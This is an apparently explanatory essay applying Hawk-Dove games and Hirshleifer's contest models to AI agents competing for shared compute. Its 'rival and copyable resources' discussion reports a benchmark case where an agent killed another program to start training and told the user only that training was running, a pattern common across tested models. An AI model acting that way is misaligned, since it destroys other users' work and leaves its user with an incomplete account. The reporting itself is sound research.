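# Does abundant compute lower cooperation among AI agents? Hirshleifer-style conflict over productive opportunities

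## The question and the basic game

Economists and biologists use simple games to study what happens when two parties can either share or fight over something that each could use. AI agents now face this situation with computing power. Suppose two colleagues each have an AI agent working on the same server. The server has one graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models, and it is free for the next hour. One agent has a model to train, the other has a large batch of images to process, and either job could fill the hour.

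An AI agent is a program that turns a language model's text into actions, such as editing files or running commands, often for hours without a person stepping in. *ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes small teams whose members run all their agents on one shared server. Each agent works inside a container, a walled-off part of the machine, and by default has no information that agents in other containers exist. People who share a server notice when it slows down and can discuss it. An agent whose command fails for lack of memory may instead keep retrying, which adds to the load. When Zou and colleagues ran 75 tasks at once on a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory, 11 failed. All 75 finished once a scheduler decided when each command would run.

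### Rival and copyable resources

Compute is the processing power and memory that programs need to run, usually measured in time on a particular kind of chip. An hour on a particular chip is a rival resource because if one job fills it, no other job can use it. Once the hour has passed, nobody can recover it.

Two agents can use the same machine without being in conflict. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents behave when another task already holds what they need, gives a condition for conflict over limited capacity. If the running task occupies C<sub>A</sub>, the new task needs C<sub>B</sub>, and the machine has C<sub>R</sub> in total, the two conflict when C<sub>A</sub> + C<sub>B</sub> > C<sub>R</sub>. On a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, jobs of 50 and 20 gigabytes can run side by side, but jobs of 50 and 40 cannot. *ClashBench* also counts it as a conflict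 when both tasks fit but one slows the other below the speed it requires. The type of resource matters because, as Zou and colleagues point out, a command that lacks memory cannot run at all, whereas too many demands on a processor only make everything slower.

Code and model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine its output, are different because a second agent can copy them without taking them from the first. Many AI services, however, combine both kinds of resource. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI automation, treats software as rival only where serving one more user takes up capacity or energy. Garrido-Merchán (2026) similarly points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that copying a dataset leaves the original intact, but hosting and maintaining it still uses up labour and equipment. Two agents can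 therefore hold identical weights and still compete for the chips to run them.

### The Hawk-Dove game

The free hour on the graphics processor is a rival resource, and the simplest model of a contest over it, the Hawk-Dove game, comes from biology. John Maynard Smith (1989) recalls in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that he and George Price argued in 1973 that game theory, devised to analyse human conflicts, could explain how animals compete. Economists have since adopted their game. In *A Model of Wealth Accumulation*, Gibaud and Weibull (2018) use it to model contests over chances to produce or trade that arise between randomly paired members of a large population.

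The two parties choose Hawk or Dove at the same time. A party that plays Hawk claims the whole opportunity, while one that plays Dove offers to share it and yields if challenged. The payoffs depend on only two numbers. The opportunity value v is what a party gains by taking everything, and the loss c is what the loser of a fight forfeits apart from the opportunity.

| | The other plays Dove | The other plays Hawk |
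|---|---|---|
| **You play Dove** | You each get v/2 | You get 0, the other gets v |
| **You play Hawk** | You get v, the other gets 0 | A fight: one of you gains v, the other loses c |

In the basic version, each side has an even chance of winning a fight, so a Hawk who meets a Hawk gets (v − c)/2 on average. For the two agents on the server, let v be one hour of useful work. If both start their jobs on the processor at once, one job survives and the other crashes, which destroys two hours of its owner's unsaved work. Then c is two hours, and each agent loses half an hour per fight on average.

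The payoff of v/2 for two Doves can be read in more than one way. Gibaud and Weibull have the parties split the opportunity equally. In Maynard Smith and Parker's *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), two animals that only display at each other have equal chances of getting the whole prize, so each gets v/2 on average. The second reading suits a job that is useless unless it gets the full hour. Two agents with such jobs could decide who gets the hour by the equivalent of a coin toss, and this would still count as sharing.

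The table also assumes that a player who yields loses nothing. A Dove who meets a Hawk leaves with what it had. On a real machine, the side that yields may lose more than the opportunity. Xie and colleagues report a case in which a user asked an agent to start a training job on the available graphics processor. Another program was already using the processor to serve a model. The agent shut that program down, started the training, and told the user only that training was running. The program that was shut down had offered no resistance, yet it suffered the kind of loss that, in the game, only the loser of a fight suffers. Across 17 models, 44.5% of runs ended with the new task complete and the earlier one broken. The agents had the system permissions to stop other programs, so the figure describes what agents do when nothing prevents them. It does not measure how often such conflicts arise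 in ordinary use.

### What counts as an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, where no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Both parties playing Dove is never an equilibrium in this game, because either could switch to Hawk and get v instead of v/2, whatever the value of c.

The other equilibria depend on c. In the server example, the loser of a fight loses more than the hour is worth. Hawk is therefore the better move against a Dove (it gains one hour instead of half an hour), while Dove is the better move against a Hawk (it loses nothing, whereas Hawk would lose half an hour on average). Since each agent does best by playing the opposite of the other, there are two Nash equilibria, one with each agent as the Hawk. The payoffs don't determine which of the two the agents will settle on. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents choose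 at random, with odds that leave the other agent indifferent between its moves.

Biologists needed a stricter concept to work out which behaviour would last in a population. Maynard Smith and Parker call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone in a population uses it, a rare newcomer with a different strategy cannot do better. They give two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that the established strategy earns more against itself than the newcomer earns against it. The second is that both earn the same against the established strategy, but the established strategy earns more against the newcomer than newcomers earn against each other.

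When c is larger than v, a population of Doves fails the test because a lone Hawk takes v from every Dove it meets, while Doves get v/2 when they meet each other. A population of Hawks also fails because Hawks lose on average when they meet each other, while a lone Dove loses nothing. A mixture of Hawk and Dove moves passes it. The share of Hawk moves rises as v grows relative to c, and is one half in the server example. According to Maynard Smith and Parker, this mixture can arise because every individual plays Hawk some of the time, or because some individuals always play Hawk and the rest never do.

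Maynard Smith and Parker counted payoffs in offspring, while Gibaud and Weibull count them in wealth. The idea applies to software agents, even if they do not reproduce, as long as users keep the agents whose strategies earn more and replace the others, or the agents adjust to what has worked. Where neither happens, as with newly set up agents, there is little reason to expect their behaviour to match the stable mixture.

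### Three measures of cooperation

A fall in cooperation among agents can mean three things: they play Dove less often (a lower cooperation rate), more of their encounters are fights (Hawk against Hawk), or they destroy more value. In the basic game, only fights destroy value. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes everything, but the total gain is still v, as it is between two Doves. A fight reduces the total to v − c.

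These measures can diverge. Suppose the agents on the server differ in wealth, such as the size of their computing budgets, and can see each other's budgets. If the richer agent always plays Hawk and the poorer always plays Dove, they never share or fight. The table below compares this arrangement with two others, using the same values as before (v is one hour and c is two).

| How the agents behave | Dove moves | Encounters with sharing | Encounters with a fight | Average work destroyed per encounter |
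|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays Dove | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Everyone picks a move by coin toss | 50% | 25% | 25% | half an hour |
| The richer takes all, the poorer yields | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The coin-tossers and the agents who defer to wealth have the same cooperation rate. The coin-tossers share a quarter of the time but lose half of the opportunities' value. Deference to wealth preserves all of the value but gives the poorer side none of it. Deference is better if the aim is to avoid waste, but not necessarily if the aim is to divide the value fairly. The cooperation rate can't be used to choose between them, because a Dove that yields is counted the same as a Dove that shares.

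Such deference is a standard prediction of the theory. Gibaud and Weibull show that if c exceeds v, wealth improves the odds of winning, and both sides can see a wide enough wealth gap, then in the only equilibrium the richer party plays Hawk and the poorer plays Dove. Maynard Smith and Parker had found more generally that a visible difference between animals usually settles a contest without a fight, even if the difference has nothing to do with strength. The rule "whoever arrived first keeps it" can be stable, and so can the opposite rule. They expected fights where the contestants have imperfect information about the difference between them. This is a serious concern for AI agents because an agent in a container may not know that it has a rival, let alone how rich the rival is.

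If the loss c from losing a fight increases, each fight destroys more, but enough parties may avoid playing Hawk that fights become rarer and total damage falls. Fights destroy wealth only if c is a real loss, like the crashed job. If the winner received what the loser gave up, a fight would only transfer wealth.

### Hirshleifer and the two questions

Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, did early work on the economics of information and later focused on conflict, according to UCLA's memorial page, *Jack Hirshleifer*. In his 2001 essay collection, *The Dark Side of the Force*, he argued that people can make a living by producing and exchanging or by taking from others, and that economists had studied the first at length and neglected the second. His questions included whether greater wealth and better productive opportunities favour peaceful settlement,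 and whether conflict makes the rich richer and the poor poorer.

Hirshleifer's own models are not Hawk-Dove games. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025), in the same tradition, defines conflict as an interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs, such as weapons, lawyers or lobbyists, and set them against each other. The parties in such a contest decide how hard to fight, whereas players in a Hawk-Dove game decide only whether to fight. Gibaud and Weibull write that they know of no closely related model in economics. Applying a result from one family of models to the other therefore requires a separate argument.

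Hirshleifer's list raises the question of whether cooperation among AI agents can fall as resources grow. The Hawk-Dove game suggests that it can, since raising the value of the resource, v, makes Hawk more tempting if the loss from fighting, c, stays the same. But more compute might also mean more free hours, so that two agents would seldom need the same one, which would favor cooperation.

The other question is whether wealth-weighted winning, the assumption that being richer makes a party more likely to win a fight, carries over to AI agents. Gibaud and Weibull find it plausible for animals, whose wealth may be muscle, and for people, who can buy weapons or good lawyers. On a shared server, however, permission to shut down another program may matter more than any budget. Hirshleifer (1991) found in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones because they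 have reason to put relatively more into fighting, and that the richer side pulls further ahead only when an advantage in fighting effort is decisive enough.

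## Why cooperation can fall as opportunities become more valuable

In a single Hawk-Dove encounter, a larger prize makes Hawk more tempting as long as the loser of a fight loses no more than before. Gibaud and Weibull model this encounter in a large population and find that the cooperation rate falls steadily to zero as the opportunity value v rises. Average wealth rises at first, then falls to zero, and recovers once v exceeds what the loser of a fight loses.

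### The model

Whenever an opportunity arises in Gibaud and Weibull's population, two randomly chosen individuals play Hawk-Dove over it, and each adds its gain or loss to its wealth. An individual's choice can depend on its own wealth and on how wealth is spread across the population, but not on the other party's wealth or on what happened in earlier encounters. Each side is equally likely to win a fight, an assumption that a later section drops.

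Individuals also occasionally lose all their wealth, and the constant δ sets how often. On average, the population loses a share δ of its wealth per unit of time, during which each individual has about two encounters. This describes AI agents only loosely. An agent can't store processor time, but it can keep the results, such as a trained model, until they go out of date.

A rise in v means that each opportunity is worth more. The number of opportunities stays the same.

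### How often individuals play Hawk

Suppose the other party plays Hawk with probability x. With the payoffs of the basic game, switching from Dove to Hawk adds v/2 whatever the other party does, and costs c/2 on average when the other party is a Hawk. The expected cost is xc/2. If x is so low that this is less than v/2, Hawk pays better and more individuals adopt it. If x is too high, they go back to Dove. The two moves are equally good when

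v/2 = xc/2, which gives x = v/c.

The Hawk rate is min(1, v/c), because a probability can't exceed one. When v is below c, the cooperation rate is 1 − v/c. A fight occurs only when two Hawks meet, so its probability is (v/c)². If v doubles but stays below c, the Hawk rate doubles and the fight rate quadruples.

Once v exceeds c, Hawk is the better move whatever the other party does, so everyone plays it. Two Hawks each gain (v − c)/2 on average, but would each have gained v/2 by sharing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

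### What happens to wealth

Every encounter adds v to the population's total wealth, minus c if it ends in a fight. The average addition is v − c(v/c)², or v(1 − v/c). Since each individual has two encounters per unit of time and shares each of them with one other party, there is one encounter per head. Average wealth w therefore grows by v(1 − v/c) per unit of time and shrinks by δw. It stops changing when the two are equal:

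w = (v/δ)(1 − v/c).

If v is greater than c, every encounter is a fight and adds only v − c, so average wealth settles at (v − c)/δ. The long-run average is always the larger of the two expressions. Gibaud and Weibull prove that, when v is below c, the population approaches the same long-run distribution of wealth wherever it starts.

The table below shows the results for c = 4 and δ = 0.1. The last column gives the average wealth of a population that always shares, which is v/δ.

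| Opportunity value v | Cooperation rate | Encounters with a fight | Long-run average wealth | Average wealth if everyone shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 6% | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 56% | 7.5 | 30 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 20 | 60 |

Wealth falls between v = 2 and v = 4 because the cooperation rate shrinks proportionally faster than the opportunity grows. A Dove gains something only when the other party is also a Dove, and in equilibrium a Hawk earns no more than a Dove. Everyone's average gain per encounter is therefore half the opportunity multiplied by the cooperation rate. When v rises from 2 to 3, half the opportunity grows from 1 to 1.5, but the chance that the other party shares drops from 50% to 25%, so the average gain falls from 0.5 to 0.375. At v = 4 nobody shares, and each individual wins 4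 as often as it loses 4, so the average gain is zero.

Beyond that point cooperation cannot fall further, so any increase in v raises wealth. Wealth reaches a local peak at v = c/2 and exceeds that level again only when v is above 1.25c, which is 5 in the example. Even at v = 5, the population has only a fifth of the wealth it would have had by sharing.

As opportunities become more valuable, cooperation falls all the way up to c, but wealth falls only between c/2 and c. Gibaud and Weibull suggest that this dip in wealth could help explain the "resource curse", the slow growth of some countries with rich natural resources. A later section reviews the evidence for the curse.

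### Why cheaper fights can make everyone poorer

If the damage from losing a fight, c, falls, fights become more frequent. As long as v stays below c, the average damage per encounter is c(v/c)², or v²/c, which grows as c shrinks. Halving c halves the damage from each fight but quadruples the number of fights, so the total damage doubles.

Suppose v = 3 and δ = 0.1. With c = 12, one encounter in sixteen is a fight and average wealth is 22.5. With c = 6, one in four is a fight and wealth is 15. With c = 3, every encounter is a fight and wealth is zero. Reducing c further raises wealth, because the fight rate can't rise any more, and wealth is back to 15 at c = 1.5. A measure that makes losing somewhat less damaging can therefore lower wealth even if one that makes it almost harmless would raise it. Gibaud and Weibull warn that insurance or a legal arrangement could backfire in this way, and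 backups might do the same among software agents, as discussed in a later section.

Trading bots on blockchains are a real case in which losing costs very little. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain, and bots on it compete to profit from small price differences between exchanges. On networks with low fees, a bot can submit a transaction without knowing whether an opportunity exists. The transaction checks for one and trades if it finds it. If there is none, or another bot took it first, the bot loses only a small fee. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attempts used more than half of the computation on two networks, Base and Optimism, in early 2025, and that only 6–12% of them led to a trade.

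An upgrade in March 2024 cut costs on Base, which then raised its capacity. By June 2025, computation for these speculative attempts had grown 184-fold, and all other computation about 11-fold. Base later raised its minimum fee in several steps, and speculative computation fell by 28% between October 2025 and February 2026. Wang and colleagues point out that other factors may have contributed.

The bots' contest differs from Hawk-Dove because they cannot choose to share and any number of them can join. In Wang and colleagues' model, attempts increase until the average one earns nothing, whatever the fee, whereas in Hawk-Dove, fighting uses up the whole gain only when v equals c. The case still supports the general mechanism that agents make more attempts when they lose little by failing.

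### Tests of other strategies

A Hawk rate of v/c is a useful prediction only if the population tends to stay at that rate. Gibaud and Weibull checked this by simulating 2,000 individuals with v = 2 and c = 4, who all played Hawk half the time. Once average wealth was near its long-run level, a tenth of the population switched to a different strategy.

In one simulation, the switchers played Hawk whenever they were richer than the poorest 30% of the population. They therefore played Hawk more often than the rest and earned less. In another, they played Hawk when they were richer than the median, and did about as well as the others because they still played Hawk about half the time. In a third, they played Hawk 90% of the time regardless of wealth, and again earned less than the others.

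By the formulas above, the third group raises the overall Hawk rate from 50% to 54%. The extra fights reduce the average gain per encounter from 0.5 to about 0.39 for the aggressive tenth and 0.42 for the majority. If these were AI agents, users who compared results would have a reason to drop the aggressive ones, but all users would be worse off until they did.

These simulations cover three alternatives at a single setting of v and c, and Gibaud and Weibull leave a fuller analysis to future research. They also say they made "heroic simplifications" in the model to allow rigorous proofs. For example, individuals lose their wealth all at once instead of gradually, and nobody decides how much to consume. The value and number of opportunities don't depend on the population's wealth, although Gibaud and Weibull think they would in reality.

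Both the 2021 revision, *Accumulation of individual fitness or wealth as a population game*, and the journal version, *The dynamics of fitness and wealth distributions* (2022), add a constant source of wealth besides contests, and long-run wealth still falls over part of the range as v rises. A steady income of y per unit of time raises average wealth by y/δ at every value of v, so average wealth no longer drops to zero at v = c, but it is still lower there than at v = c/2.

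### The premises of the argument

The conclusion that cooperation falls as v rises depends on five premises:

1. The two parties are strangers who meet once.
2. They choose their moves at the same time.
3. They value gains and losses in proportion to their size.
4. Nobody outside the encounter punishes Hawks or protects Doves.
5. The cost of losing c stays the same when v rises.

Two agents that share a server for months will meet many times rather than once. Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, simulated pairs of animals that played each other for 1,000 rounds, in which one was usually the stronger fighter. Sharing was stable only when fighting did little harm and the animals were about equally strong. In most other cases the stable outcome was dominance, in which one animal takes the resource and the other yields.

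Hall and colleagues set the value of the resource at 1 throughout, so a fight that does little damage in their model corresponds to a valuable opportunity in Gibaud and Weibull's. For evenly matched agents, repetition can therefore reverse the prediction. They may share under conditions where strangers would all play Hawk, because each can respond to a Hawk move by playing Hawk the next time they meet. If the agents are unequal, repetition tends to end the fights without leading to sharing. An agent that starts every task with no memory of earlier ones doesn't benefit from repetition, because it is in the position of a stranger even if it meets the same rival every day.

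Suppose one agent moves first and the other sees the move before responding. If v is less than c, the first agent plays Hawk and the second yields, since it would lose more from a fight, on average, than it would gain. No fights occur, and the cooperation rate is 50% at every v below c. Once v exceeds c, the second agent does better by fighting back, and every encounter becomes a fight. Cooperation therefore falls suddenly, instead of gradually as it does when agents move simultaneously. With c = 4 and δ = 0.1, average wealth would climb to almost 40 as v approached 4 and then collapse.

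An experiment with language models suggests that the order of moves matters in practice too. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used a classic computer science puzzle in which five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat and the group is in deadlock. When five copies of the same model acted simultaneously, between 25% (GPT-5.2) and 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of runs ended in deadlock. When the copies acted in turn, three of the five models never deadlocked. Grok 4.1 still did in 25% of runs, down from 70%. Claude Opus 4.5 did not improve (60%, compared with 55% when its copies acted simultaneously), largely because its agents kept waiting. Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 runs. The experiment also doesn't test the formula v/c,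 because the value of the forks never varied.

**Gains in proportion to size**

A job that needs one hour gains nothing from a second. If two agents with such jobs both find a free two-hour slot, half is enough for each. Playing Hawk then brings an agent no more than playing Dove if the other shares, and risks a fight if the other doesn't. As long as an agent would lose more from a lost fight than it would gain by finishing its job, neither has a reason to play Hawk, and extending the slot to four hours doesn't change this.

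By contrast, some jobs are useless unless they get the whole slot. If the agents have no way to toss a coin for the slot, two Doves gain nothing, and the same reasoning as before gives a Hawk rate of 2v/(v + c). This rate still rises with v, but it is higher than when the agents can split the slot. With v at one hour and c at two, it is two thirds instead of one half.

The baseline has no outside enforcement. It describes agents that start jobs directly on a shared processor with nobody to stop them. Gibaud and Weibull also analyse a version with a law against Hawk, which lowers the Hawk rate. A later section compares that version with how operators allocate shared compute.

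### Does the loss grow with the prize?

The fifth premise matters most, because the Hawk rate depends only on the ratio of v to c. Suppose c grows in proportion to v, so that c = kv for some constant k greater than one. The Hawk rate is then v/(kv), or 1/k, whatever the size of the prize. So more valuable opportunities have no effect on cooperation, and average wealth rises in proportion to v with no dip.

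In an intermediate case, part of the loss might be fixed and part grow with the prize. The table compares three cases, again with δ = 0.1. All three start at v = 2 with c = 4.

| v | c stays at 4 | c = 2 + v | c = 2v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hawk rate 50%, wealth 10 | Hawk rate 50%, wealth 10 | Hawk rate 50%, wealth 10 |
| 4 | Hawk rate 100%, wealth 0 | Hawk rate 67%, wealth 13.3 | Hawk rate 50%, wealth 20 |
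| 6 | Hawk rate 100%, wealth 20 | Hawk rate 75%, wealth 15 | Hawk rate 50%, wealth 30 |

In the middle column, cooperation falls but the population becomes richer. More generally, the cooperation rate falls whenever c rises by a smaller percentage than v, until it reaches zero. Wealth never falls if each extra unit of v adds at least one unit to c. Cooperation therefore falls under a wider range of conditions than wealth does.

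#### Lost work

When a fight stops an AI agent's job, one obvious loss is the unsaved work. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) uses 11 months of data from two of Meta's clusters to estimate how much work interruptions destroy. Large training jobs there typically save their progress every hour, so an interruption destroys an average of half an hour of work per chip. That comes to 500 chip-hours for a job on 1,000 chips and 4 chip-hours for a job on 8.

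Whether the loss c grows in proportion to the prize v depends on why the opportunity is more valuable. If agents start to compete for blocks of 1,000 chips instead of 8, and the loser's interrupted job is equally large, the prize and the loss grow by the same factor, so the Hawk rate stays the same. If they compete for the same chips over a longer period, the prize grows but the loss remains half an hour per chip, so cooperation falls. With a slot of several hours, v would be well above c, and the model would predict that everyone plays Hawk.

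*Modeling The Temporally Constrained Preemptions of Transient Cloud VMs* (2019) deals with rented cloud machines that the provider can take back early. If a job never saves its progress and an interruption is equally likely at any moment, the interruption wastes half of the job on average, so the loss is proportional to the job's length. The Hawk rate can then be constant across job sizes and still be high. If the prize is enough time for a whole job and the loss is half a job, v is twice c, and the model predicts that everyone plays Hawk at every size. A proportional loss preserves some cooperation only if it exceeds the prize.

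Other losses do not depend on the size of the prize. A trading bot pays the same fee for a failed attempt whether it was after one dollar or a thousand. Still other losses may not affect the agent's choice at all, such as damage to its user's other work when developers have trained it only to finish its task. The c in the formula includes only the part of the loss that affects the agent's decision, so for such an agent it could be close to zero even when fights are very destructive.

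#### Lost opportunities

The loser of a fight can also miss later opportunities. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, defines the cost of losing as the difference between what an animal can expect after retreating and what it can expect after fighting and losing. On this definition, c depends on what else is available. An agent that spends a day recovering from a crash misses that day's opportunities, and it loses more if opportunities in general have become more valuable.

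Křivan and Cressman (2022), in *The asymmetric Hawk-Dove game with costs measured as time lost*, analyse a version of the game in which time is the only cost. Every payoff is a multiple of the resource's value, v, so v cancels out when Hawk is compared with Dove, and a general rise in v doesn't change the equilibria. In one of their examples, an encounter takes one unit of time and the loser of a fight needs ten more to recover. The population can then settle at about 48% Hawks. But if it starts with more than about 92% Hawks, it moves to 100% and stays there whatever the value of v, because a lone Dove among Hawks never wins anything.

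The result changes if only one opportunity becomes more valuable. The loser then misses only ordinary opportunities while it recovers, so c stays roughly fixed while v rises, and Hawk becomes more tempting. Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, found that whether contestants fight to the death depends partly on how much the prize is worth compared with what they can still expect from the future. A general rise in what an hour of compute can produce might therefore leave cooperation unchanged, whereas a single chance to use an exceptionally large cluster could reduce it.

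Grafen's definition also explains why some contestants fight even when they will probably lose. Suppose an animal needs a long-lasting territory to breed, and hardly any are vacant. If it always retreats from owners, it will almost certainly never breed, so it loses little even if it dies fighting. Grafen calls this the "desperado effect". Speckled wood butterflies, by contrast, compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, which disappear within hours while new ones form elsewhere, so a butterfly that retreats can soon find another. An agent that can wait for the next free hour on a server is like the butterfly. But if its job is worthless unless it runs tonight and this is the last free slot, it has almost nothing to lose by fighting, whatever the slot is worth.

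## Hirshleifer's contests: when the parties choose how hard to fight

The Hawk-Dove game leaves out how hard each side tries to win. Suppose two agents on the shared server are waiting for the graphics processor, which goes to whichever agent sends the first request after it becomes free. An agent can check once a minute or a thousand times a second. Checking more often improves its chances but takes processing power away from its own work. Hirshleifer's models describe contests of this kind. In some of them, a more valuable opportunity leaves the rate of waste unchanged, while in others it starts a fight where there had been none.

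### How effort turns into success

*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares two contest success functions, which turn two sides' efforts, C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub>, into their chances of winning, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>. If the prize is divisible, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> can also be the shares each side gets.

The ratio form comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how firms and interest groups compete for government favours:

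p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>2</sub> = (C<sub>1</sub>/C<sub>2</sub>)<sup>m</sup>

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. An agent that puts in twice as much effort as its rival wins two times in three if m = 1, and four times in five if m = 2. At m = 0 each side has an even chance regardless of effort, and at very high values of m the side with slightly more effort is almost certain to win.

In the difference form, the odds depend on the gap between the two efforts:

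p<sub>1</sub> = 1/(1 + exp(k(C<sub>2</sub> − C<sub>1</sub>)))

Here exp(x) means e<sup>x</sup>, where e is about 2.718, and k is the decisiveness. With k = 0.04, a lead of 25 units gives a 73% chance of winning, whether the efforts are 25 and 0 or 1,025 and 1,000. In the ratio form with m = 1, the same lead gives a 100% chance when the efforts are 25 and 0, but only a 51% chance when they are 1,025 and 1,000.

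The two forms therefore differ most when one side does nothing. In the ratio form, that side loses everything if its rival makes any effort. In the difference form, it keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the prize. Hirshleifer considered this realistic for many conflicts, because even a victor who meets no resistance has to make an effort to find and extract the spoils.

### The ratio form: constant waste and no peace

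Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize of value V, and each unit of effort costs one unit of value. A side's average payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by V, minus its effort. If both sides currently spend C, one more unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about m/(4C). That extra chance is worth mV/(4C), and each side increases its effort until the gain no longer exceeds the cost of one:

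mV/(4C) = 1, which gives C = mV/4.

With m = 1, each side spends a quarter of the prize. If V is 100, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so it gains 25 on average. If the rivals had shared the prize without any effort, each would have gained 50. If V is 1,000, each spends 250 and gains 250 on average. The total waste is ten times as large, but it is still half the prize.

The wasted share is m/2, whatever the value of V, and reaches 100% at m = 2. If the formula held above that, each side would spend more than it could expect to win, so a rational contestant would rather stay out. Abbink explains in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict* that in the only equilibria above m = 2, the contestants choose their efforts at random.

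Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, point out that a more valuable prize leads both sides to spend more on fighting but still leaves them better off, because their winnings grow by more than their spending. Average income therefore never dips as the prize grows, unlike average wealth in Gibaud and Weibull's model.

Peace, meaning that neither side makes any effort, is never an equilibrium in the ratio form. If both agents on the server agreed never to check the processor, either could break the agreement with a single request and raise its chance of success from 50% to 100%. This holds for a prize V of any size, so there is no peaceful equilibrium for an increase in V to destroy.

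### The difference form: peace up to a threshold

In the difference form, a tiny effort brings only a tiny advantage. If neither side is making any effort, the first unit raises a side's chance of winning by about k/4, which is worth kV/4. Further units add less and less. If the first unit is not worth its cost of one, no larger effort pays either. Peace is therefore an equilibrium when kV/4 is at most 1, which means

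V ≤ 4/k.

Hirshleifer gives an example with k = 0.04 and V = 100, which is exactly at the threshold. Neither side makes any effort, and each gains 50 on average.

Above the threshold, no pair of fixed efforts is stable between equal rivals. Suppose k is still 0.04 but the prize is now worth 200. If one agent spends nothing, the other does best by spending about 44. The best reply to 44 is 88, and the best reply to 88 is 132. Against a rival that spends 132, however, an agent does best by spending nothing, since it would otherwise have to spend 176 to win 171 on average. The rival can then cut its spending back to 44, and the cycle repeats. In equilibrium, each agent chooses its effort at random so that its rival cannot predict and exploit it.

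The difference form thus supports the Hawk-Dove result that cooperation can fall as opportunities become more valuable, though the fall is less gradual. With k = 0.04, peace is unaffected as V rises from 20 to 90, but it has ended by the time V reaches 110.

The threshold also depends on the cost of effort. If a unit costs a instead of one, peace holds up to V = 4a/k, so halving the cost halves the largest prize that rivals will share peacefully. An agent that can repeat a request a thousand times at almost no cost to itself may have a threshold close to zero. In the ratio form, rivals respond to a lower cost by exerting more effort, and they waste the same share of the prize as before. The difference form predicts that peace breaks down as V grows only if the cost of effort doesn't rise in step with V. The Hawk-Dove result similarly requires the loss c to stay fixed.

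### When one side has more at stake

Hirshleifer also considers a contest in which the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. In the difference form with k = 0.04, the side with more at stake spends 65.8 and the other spends nothing. The table compares this with the ratio form at m = 1.

| | Difference form, k = 0.04 | Ratio form, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Effort of the side that values the prize at 400** | 65.8 | 64 |
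| **Effort of the side that values it at 100** | 0 | 16 |
| **Chances of winning** | 93.3% and 6.7% | 80% and 20% |
| **Average payoffs** | 307.4 and 6.7 | 256 and 4 |

The side with less at stake does slightly better in the difference form, where it submits, than in the ratio form, where it fights. The difference-form outcome resembles a Hawk facing a Dove that yields, except that the winner has to spend effort to dominate. In the ratio form, neither side submits completely, because if one made no effort, the other could take the whole prize with the smallest effort.

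One side submits only when the two sides' stakes differ greatly. When their valuations are close, the weaker side would rather challenge its rival than accept a small share, and at least one side chooses its effort at random. For AI agents, stakes might differ because of deadlines.

### Which formula fits a contest

Garfinkel and Skaperdas review ways to derive both formulas from assumptions about luck. Suppose each side's performance is its effort plus a random amount, and the side that performs better wins. With a suitable distribution of the random amounts, this gives the difference form. If the random amount multiplies effort instead, a suitable distribution gives the ratio form, and a higher m means luck matters less.

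This explains why the size of the prize matters in only one of them. When luck adds a random amount of a fixed typical size, a small effort has little effect on who wins, and a small prize does not justify a large effort. When luck instead multiplies effort, its effect shrinks along with the efforts, so any effort beats none.

The contest for the free processor fits the ratio form. If both agents send requests at random moments, the chance that the next request comes from a particular agent equals its share of all requests, which is the ratio form with m = 1. If an operator instead gives the hour to the agent with the more convincing written case, and judges with random errors of a fixed typical size, the contest is closer to the difference form. Both agents might then send a one-line request for an ordinary hour, but put much more effort into long applications for a week on a large cluster.

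Hirshleifer suggested that the ratio form suits battles on open ground where both sides are well informed and weapons keep working at full strength, while the difference form suits conflicts with hiding places, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. He also thought that extra force helps most when the two sides are almost equal, since a slight superiority can decide a battle. The difference form has this property, but in the ratio form with m = 3, extra effort raises a side's chance of winning most when that chance is only one in three.

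Most research on conflict uses the ratio form, partly for convenience. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, economists use the difference form less because many models that use it have no equilibrium in fixed efforts. In 2006 they knew of no empirical estimates of any contest success function. The popularity of models in which the wasted share stays constant is therefore weak evidence that the share stays constant in real contests.

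### Dividing resources between work and fighting

So far, the prize has come from outside. In the model behind *The Paradox of Power*, the parties produce the prize themselves, and whatever they spend on fighting reduces it. *Production Conflict Models* explains that an additional party can therefore add to what there is to share, whereas in a contest over a fixed prize it is only another rival.

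In Hirshleifer's model, two sides start with resources R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub>. Each divides its resources between productive effort E and fighting effort F. All output goes into a common pool, and the ratio form determines how much of the pool each side receives. In the simplest case, one unit of productive effort yields one unit of output, and the two sides' outputs add up:

I = E<sub>1</sub> + E<sub>2</sub> = R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> − F<sub>1</sub> − F<sub>2</sub>.

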